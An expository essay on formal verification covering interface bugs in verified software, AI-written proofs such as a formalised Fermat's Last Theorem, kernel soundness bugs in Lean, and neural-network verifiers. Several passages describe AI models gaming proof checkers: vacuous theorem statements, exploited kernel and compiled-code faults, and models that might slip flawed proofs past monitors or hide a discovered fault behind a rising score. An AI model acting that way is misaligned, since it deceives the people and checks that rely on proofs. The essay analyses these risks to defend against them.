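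The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had stated or proved any property. A ZIP file records the size of its contents. The library used this number without comparing it with the size of the actual file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes and computes the sum in 64 bits. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, which can overwrite the memory beyond them. This is the same kind of error as in the subtraction version of `maximum`, but it affected every version of Lean 4.

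Fuzzing found no bugs in lean-zip's proved code in 105 million runs. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than the number of runs might suggest, because the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents many of those even in programs without theorems. The agent also credited the type system for the result.

### Why defects gather at the edges

In all of these systems, as in seL4, the defects were in specifications, interfaces and tools. To some extent this has to be true, because if a proof really excludes a kind of error from some code, any error of that kind must be somewhere else. But such small areas can contain surprisingly many defects. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. The library's tools generate 135,000 lines of code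 from proved source, and about 1,800 further lines connect that code to particular machines. Developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found errors in the 1,800 lines.

At an interface, people describe the same thing twice, once in the proof and once in the code or hardware, and no checker compares the two. CompCert's developers had to keep a list of overwritten registers in one file consistent with the instructions in another. Verdi's developers had to describe how a disk behaves and then use a real one. These interfaces are small enough to test intensively. Fonseca and colleagues built tests only for interfaces, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

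### Looking for a counterexample

None of these studies found a real counterexample, meaning a program that violated a theorem about it even though the theorem's assumptions were true. The nearest candidates come from libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which its critics call CE Labs. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded the same day by reporting three. The two companies were already quarrelling in public, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

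One bug concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. At one step, it expands a d-bit number by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1664, which is right for the opposite step, where the divisor is 3329. When d is 1, it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0, and 1 into 2496 instead of 1665. (Symbolic Software says that the specification was wrong on every input for all five values of d it lists, but when d is 11, it correctly turns 0 into 0.)

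The library's code did this step correctly, so it disagreed with the specification, and any attempt to prove that the two matched should have failed. Nobody noticed because the developers had told the verifier to accept that part without checking it, as "sorry" does in Isabelle. The second bug was also an error in the specification, and the code was again correct. The third was a false lemma that numbers from 0 to 4095 fit in a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ran them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, and Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code had to pass verification again.

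No checker had accepted the false claims in these cases, so they are a reason not to take the word "verified" on trust, but they aren't evidence against checked proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later extended Symbolic Software's findings to 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Four were in specifications and proofs, and nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what their proofs covered and whether they ran those proofs automatically.

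## What changes when AI systems write the proofs and attack the checkers?

The main practical objection to proof has long been the money and labor it takes. In 1979 Maurer put the cost of a correctness proof for a two-page program at about $10,000, and the original seL4 proof took 11 person-years. In 2008 Thomas Hales gave a week of one person's work as the standard for turning a textbook page of mathematics into a machine-checked proof. During 2026, AI systems made many such proofs easy to produce. They were also good at finding faults in proof checkers. Those faults matter because nobody will read most of the new proofs, so trust in them depends on the checker.

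### What AI-written proofs cost

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in early September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof, writing it out in steps a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, and that by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, wrote that the formalisation covered thousands of pages of published mathematics. At Hales's rate, 2,000 pages would take one person nearly 40 years.

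This ability is very new. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. By November the company Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. Both sides of the 1979 dispute could use that result, because mathematicians had missed these errors over decades of reading, but none of the errors threatened the theorem.

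The agents had a human proof of Fermat's theorem to follow, but most programs come with no proof. AI systems have still proved some real programs correct. A general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving produced the compression library lean-zip. A slide in *Lean*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), includes the comment that this "was not expected to be possible yet". Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), of the company Runtime Verification, used software tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean. Two specialised AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then wrote the proofs.

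For operating-system code there is a careful measurement. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model on about 26,000 seL4 theorems and their human proofs, then tried it on about 2,800 others. Their system searches for a proof one step at a time:

1. Isabelle displays what remains to be proved, and the model suggests 128 possible next steps.
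2. Isabelle tries each suggestion. If it rejects one, a repair program may change it, for example by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with the most similar name that does.
3. Two testing tools look for counterexamples to whatever remains to be proved. If they find one, the system abandons that line of attack.
4. The system continues from the most promising positions. If it gets stuck, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's existing automatic prover.

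The third step uses testing during the search for a proof. For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model proposed 8,445 proof steps. About 44% led to duplicate positions, and counterexamples ruled out just over half of the rest.

The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It did much worse on hard theorems, proving about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

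He and colleagues also simulated a collaboration in which a person writes the beginning of a proof and the system completes it. They report a saving of 79.8% in expert effort, but this figure gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof, and 77.6 of the 79.8 points come from theorems that the system proved with no help. The proofs it could replace make up 36.2% of all the lines, so about a third is a better estimate of the proof writing it would have saved. People would still have had to write most of the long proofs.

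Today's best systems would probably do better. He and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They also gave a three-step seL4 proof to two much larger models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both failed, partly because they cited lemmas that didn't exist. Less than a year later, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Deciding what to prove

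He and colleagues gave their system theorems that people had already stated. Writing a specification is a separate job from constructing a proof, and they say both demand immense human effort. Even the simplest abstract specification of seL4 takes about 3,000 lines of Isabelle, and somebody had to decide that each line described what the kernel should do.

In some projects, the specification takes little work to write. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes 1,276 verified translations from Rocq to Lean. The developers estimate that verifying them by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years. A program generated all the specifications, and nobody had to define "correct" case by case, because a translation is correct when it means the same as the original. The same approach would work for replacing an old program with a faster one that behaves identically. It doesn't help with new software, or with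 old software whose behaviour is wrong.

More often, the people writing a proof have to ask an expert what to prove. Android apps communicate with system services through a component called Binder, whose driver in the Linux kernel has to process data that an attacker may control. According to Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, the team asked the driver's maintainer what was worth proving before proving anything about it. The maintainer named two properties: no input from an ordinary program may make the code panic, which would halt the system, and cleanup must exactly match the objects that the driver translated. An AI system could have proved many other true statements about Binder that were useless. These two properties are short to state, but choosing them required someone who knew how the driver could fail.

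Writing the specification can also be useful in itself. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain developer began a proof before it had any code, working from a written description of an account-balance rule meant to ensure that accounts could pay their fees. Within a few weeks, trying to state and prove that guarantee exposed a mistake in the rule. The early proof was about a mathematical model, and the developers later had to prove that their C++ function matched it.

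Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that specifications would become the main difficulty once AI could write proofs, and current prices support that prediction. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that OpenAI spent $100 to $1,000 on computing for each mathematical result it released in October. Paying a specialist to check carefully that a formal statement means what it should could easily cost as much.

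### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

People who write proofs by hand usually want to know whether a claim is true. AI developers often train models by rewarding them for each proof that a checker accepts, which rewards any way of getting a proof accepted, whether or not it is valid. Klaus and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's proof kernel checks every proof. This is right only if the kernel is sound, and it doesn't ensure that the theorem is the one the user wanted.

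Suppose a user asks an AI system to prove `maximum` correct and also lets it write the theorem. The system could state that whenever n < k and k < n, the result m meets both conditions. No numbers satisfy that premise, so the theorem is true of every program, including the one that returns n + k + 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof. A reader would see the problem at once here, but it is harder to spot when the statement looks correct and relies on a faulty definition many files away. Lean also lets a file change its own notation, so "m ≥ n" may not mean what the reader expects.

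On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, the largest test so far of how well AI-written theorems match their descriptions. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs.

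None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, which is weak evidence that formal checking works. If errors were equally common with and without code, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that three random errors all fell among the manuscripts without it. The three withdrawals also weren't independent, since the same sign error caused all of them.

Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that did have code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had published code to go with each manuscript, and some of that code seems to have been unfinished. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have believed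 that Lean had checked the main result.

People can find such mismatches without reading the proof. OpenAI's theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has a 199-page manuscript. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained that nobody would read a 20,000-line proof, and nobody will read 13 million lines. For this theorem, readers can leave the proof to the checker if they read the nine-line statement and trust a widely used definition.

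People don't always do even that much reading. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-written Lean code.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The user writes the theorem in a separate file. Comparator runs the untrusted code in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the user's theorem. This prevents an AI system from substituting a similar-looking theorem, but the user's own statement can still be wrong.

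### Faults in the checker

A checked proof can also mislead if the checker accepts a false step. One such step is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. In March 2026, testers working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's proof kernel. Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026 credit Patrick Hulin for finding, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a soundness bug in Lean's proof kernel. A hostile program could exploit that bug only while running inside Lean, where it already had more direct ways to cheat.

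A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed a more serious fault. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for almost a century. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

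According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), when Lean's proof kernel processed one kind of data-type definition, it dropped any argument that the rest of the definition didn't use, and so never checked it. The disproof contained an invalid expression in such an argument. Nanoda did check these arguments, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug that let this expression through. Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

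According to Lean's notice of July 28 (2026), comparator didn't protect against this fault because it relies on the same proof kernel. The developers then looked for more faults. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), from August 10, list twelve changes to the proof kernel and related code. The developers describe five of these as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July. They say two of the five bugs could have let a false proof past comparator if the user had not also run an external checker.

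The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault in September, again with help from GPT-5.6. Lean can settle some questions quickly by running a compiled program and accepting its answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and use this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

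The fault was outside the proof kernel. Lean had two descriptions of one function, and nothing checked that they agreed on every input. This resembles the faults at the edges of CompCert and Verdi. Anyone who lets Lean rely on compiled code adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists that extra assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on.

### Checking the checkers

The oldest defence is to keep the proof kernel small enough for people to inspect all of it. Lean's history supports this. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, according to *Lean4Lean*, which describes Mario Carneiro's work on verifying a checker for Lean in Lean itself. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel to make it faster, adding special treatment of large numbers, nested data types and the operation that extracts one component of a structure. These extensions introduced soundness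 bugs. The Collatz disproof exploited the treatment of nested data types in Lean's kernel and of the component operation in nanoda.

Another defence is to have several people write checkers independently. A Lean presentation from June 2026 argues that disagreement between independent proof kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The argument is strong for accidental errors, because checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same faulty proof.

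The argument is weaker against an attacker, who doesn't submit proofs at random. The bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, but one proof exploited both. Unlike the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, this one was deliberate. An attacker still needs a usable bug in every checker at the same time. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers current. The checkers also have to be independent. The checker in Carneiro's project shared the fault in Lean's proof kernel because he had copied the kernel's treatment of data types.

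A checker is a program too, so one can prove it correct. Kumar co-created Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid theorems. (His company uses Candle, and the false disproof was part of its launch publicity.) Such a proof removes most of the places where a bug like Lean's could occur, but one must still trust the other proof assistant that checked it and the ordinary hardware that Candle runs on.

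Mathematics also limits how far this can go. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent therefore has to assume a stronger theory, standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians would worry about those axioms, and the faults of 2026 were all in programs, not in the logic.

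### How much the faults matter

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, argued in January 2026 that faults in proof assistants had rarely spoiled real work. One would expect this when users are honest, because they try to prove things they have good reason to believe, in ordinary ways, and seldom reach the unusual cases where a checker fails. After the Collatz disproof, Paulson acknowledged in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knew somebody would discover a "new and monstrous bug" the next day.

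Paulson's record comes from a period when almost nobody was trying to cheat. An attacker looks for the very errors that Hoare guessed would rarely affect ordinary users. De Moura expects the attacks to continue. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Kumar's disproof is evidence of what a model can do when a person directs it. People who train models on theorem proving have to worry that a model will cheat this way on its own initiative, but the disproof isn't evidence that one has done so.

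Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will post an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator and attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but has a flaw that takes them at least 48 hours to find. Both expect more soundness bugs and more capable attackers, so they mainly disagree about how quickly expert readers would find the flaw. The one betting that it will happen argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. A model that had learned to get flawed proofs past both Lean and the systems monitoring it could probably fool people too.

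The other specialist, who reviews Lean code for a living, thinks such tricks are brittle and easy to spot. Every false proof has to end up as plain data that people can examine in many ways. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the Collatz disproof's bad definition as ordinary source code, because an earlier stage of Lean checks what the proof kernel missed.

That is a good reason to expect people to catch a false proof of a famous conjecture, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch a false proof about software. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts within hours because they find it hard to believe. A false proof that a routine in a device driver never panics would surprise nobody, and people might not look at it until the driver crashed. A false lemma deep inside 13 million lines could go unnoticed in the same way, unless the final theorem is itself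 surprising.

People thus come to trust a proof kernel much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said mathematicians come to trust a theorem. More than 750 people have contributed to Lean's library of over 270,000 theorems. Their work exercised the kernel, but honest proofs did not expose the July faults. Then Hulin and Kumar attacked the kernel, Gopinathan isolated the fault, Lean's developers repaired it, and their colleague Joachim Breitner reviewed the change. This process works far better on one kernel than it could on millions of lines of proof, because a single repair protects every theorem that users recheck afterwards. But it depends on people reporting the faults they find. If a model discovered a fault during training and its developers noticed only a rising score, nobody would report it.

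## What can be proved about a neural network, and how?

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, so a useful proof about it has to account for all of them, and there may be millions. People use a program called a neural network verifier, which tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set.

Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write the task as:

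x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the function that the network computes, X is the set of inputs, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier may prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, find a counterexample, or run out of time and give no answer.

### Aircraft and photographs

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with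 the lowest score.

Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even a clean run of that length would only have put the failure rate below two per million. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties, including these:

- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.
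- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.

Each property gives exact ranges for the inputs, so X contains infinitely many encounters. In the first example, Y contains every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" isn't the lowest.

An aviation expert can judge whether these properties are right, but the properties fall well short of a full specification, and each concerns only one piece of advice at a time. Fink and colleagues distinguish them from properties of a feedback loop, in which the network's output affects its next input. For example, when an aircraft turns, the other one appears at a new angle and the network has to advise again. To prove that the two never collide, engineers would also need a mathematical model of how aircraft move, and most methods for analyzing such loops can follow them for only a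 limited number of steps.

Photographs of pedestrians have no such description, so researchers usually start from one photograph, x₀, that the network labels c, and ask about its neighbours. Local robustness means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance, ε, of a given input:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j

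Here f_c(x) is the network's score for label c, and the network chooses the label with the highest score. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 1/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by one step, a change people can't see. A tiny photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images are this close to it, far too many to test.

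### A network with two hidden units

A verifier's methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the network compute:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose someone wants to prove that y is never below −0.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

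1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is smallest when h₁ is as small as possible and h₂ is as large as possible, which gives 0 − 1 = −1.

This proves that y ≥ −1, which is true but too weak. For y to equal −1, h₁ would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h₂ would have to be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. No input meets both conditions. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it computes the range of each unit separately and doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

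This method of carrying ranges through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation. With intervals, it takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, so it is practical even for large networks. But the ranges tend to become looser with every layer, and after many layers they may be too wide to prove anything useful.

### Straight lines instead of bends

A method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is x₁ + x₂. The other unit, h₂, is harder because x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. The graph of h₂ against x₁ − x₂ is flat up to zero and then rises.

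CROWN encloses the bend between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph never goes above the line that joins its two ends, so:

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

Substituting this into y = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ gives:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. That is just enough to prove the property.

Replacing a bend with straight lines is called linear relaxation. The lower line's slope can vary, and an extension called α-CROWN adjusts it to make the final bound as tight as possible, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts weights in training. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus movements along fixed directions. Two units can share a direction, so zonotopes preserve part of the connection between units that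 intervals lose. In this example, the usual zonotope calculation also gives −0.5.

Linear relaxation still isn't exact. If the property had been y ≥ −0.4, it would have failed, even though that is true as well.

### Splitting into cases

The proof that `maximum` is correct divided all inputs into those where n < k and those where it isn't. The same approach works here, using the sign of x₁ − x₂:

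- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then h₂ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither 2x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ can be negative, so y ≥ 0. This bound is stronger than the original property requires, so it proves that property. It is also the best possible bound, because y is 0 when both inputs are 0.

A verifier that uses branch and bound combines such splits with the methods that need less computation. It calculates a bound and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks a unit whose sign is undecided, splits the problem into two cases, and calculates a new bound for each. It keeps splitting the cases it can't yet prove until none remain or it finds a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the leading verifier,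 α,β-CROWN, which works this way and uses a graphics processor (GPU) for speed. The β in its name refers to extra parameters that incorporate each case's assumed sign into the bound.

A verifier can also split the input ranges and check each part separately. Halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ gives four boxes. Interval arithmetic proves y ≥ −0.5 in two of them and y ≥ 0.5 in the other two, which is enough for the proof. Splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but halving the range of every one of the 3,072 values in a small photograph would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

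Splitting inputs can also go on forever. Suppose the property is y ≥ 0. For the box in which both inputs run from 0 to s, interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −s, so no box in that corner is ever small enough to prove the property. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* for regions on the boundary between two answers, which a naive verifier would subdivide forever. Splitting on the signs of units always ends, because a network has finitely many units.

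But the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so k undecided units can give 2ᵏ cases. If all 300 units in an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

### Leaving the bends until later

Reluplex, the verifier built by Katz and colleagues, looks for a counterexample by treating the network as a set of equations and inequalities. In the small example, it would search for values of x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 that make y less than −0.5. If no such values exist, the property holds.

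Apart from the bends, every equation is linear, and a standard algorithm called simplex solves linear problems efficiently. Reluplex extends simplex by letting a unit temporarily have the wrong value. For example, h₂ might be 0.5 while x₁ − x₂ is 0. Reluplex then corrects one of the two values, which may make another equation false, and carries on. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times.

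This worked much better than using general-purpose solvers. Two well-known ones, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks within four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds determined the signs of all the others. The threshold property needed about 37,000 splits per network, compared with the 10⁹⁰ cases that might have been necessary.

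Reluplex was still slow. It proved that property for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. Its successor, Marabou, is also solver-based.

Reluplex also found that 35 networks violated one of the ten properties, which was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they might advise an aircraft already turning to keep turning. The researchers reported that this was later judged acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

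### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for them all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a puzzle requires "a or b or not c". This fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A single unit can detect the failure:

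max(0, c − a − b)

A network can have one unit for each requirement of a puzzle whose variables are 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 if the inputs break its requirement and 0 if they meet it, and the network adds up these outputs. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also adds x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total is then zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output stays above zero could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

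This result concerns the worst case over all possible networks. If computer scientists are right about NP-complete problems, no verifier can settle every query about every network in time that grows only moderately with the network's size. This doesn't mean that the networks people train are hard to verify, or that every large network is. A verifier can also be fast on every query if it is allowed to answer "unknown". Even the puzzles aren't always hard in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 of them in network form, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

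Anyone can check a counterexample found by a verifier by running the network on it once. But when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there may be no short way to check the claim, so users have to trust the verifier's code and its handling of rounding errors.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight participating teams. Thirteen verifiers took part in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer.

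The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the queries on a machine with a single GPU. Vibecheck came second, settling 92% with no answers marked incorrect. Two researchers built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These were the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advice in a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
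| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same label for a whole box of inputs | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits nearly respected | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, sometimes to changes in one pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |
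| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verifiers have become much better at handling ACAS Xu, and three of them settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Other problem sets included properties such as monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output, and the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone controlled by a network.

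The overall rate of 94% depends heavily on which queries the organisers included. Nearly a third came from the tiny sentence filters, and without them the winner's rate was 91%. Some other sets lowered the rate because the people who proposed them had removed the easy queries. For CIFAR-100, for example, they left out every photograph that plain CROWN could handle.

The number of weights is also a poor measure of how hard a query is. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but if only one pixel can change, the signs of most units may already be fixed. Fink and colleagues estimate that the best methods can verify networks with tens of thousands of units. Researchers can certify larger networks by adding random noise to the input and sampling the outputs, but the guarantee then holds with a stated level of confidence rather than certainty.

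### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. A transformer calculates how strongly the parts of the input influence one another by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. Fixing the signs of its units therefore doesn't leave a linear problem, unlike in the small example.

The 2026 competition included two transformers that label photographs. Their developers kept them small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The models labelled only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. For an ε of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in 123 of 200 cases. Another verifier, ACT, reported proving it in all 200, but the developers had removed nearly all photographs with counterexamples from this set, so it was a poor test for false claims of robustness.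 The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other queries as incorrect.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is far larger, with 124 million weights in its smallest version. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, then uses the embeddings to choose the next token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that this choice would stay the same if the embeddings changed slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

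These certificates aren't strictly proofs, because the method relies on an estimated error, which it multiplies by a safety factor. The researchers chose a factor of 2 because it removed the false certificates seen in their tests. With a factor of 1.5, the rate would have been 54%. A small change to an embedding also may not correspond to any change in the text, since the model only receives embeddings of actual tokens.

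*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one small mechanism in GPT-2, which handles quotation marks, with a program simple enough to analyse, and adjusts the rest of the model to fit. It then proves several properties of the mechanism for 1,280 prompts. Running all the prompts would have been enough to check some of these properties, such as whether two versions give the same answers, but not those that cover continuous ranges of values. The paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

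People usually want to know how a model behaves on every text it might receive. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the worst case. Verifiers that read the weights can avoid this by covering many inputs at once, but they need a compact description of those inputs. A box, which sets a range for each variable, works well for the speeds of two aircraft, but nobody has a similarly simple description of all the ways to ask for instructions for making a weapon.

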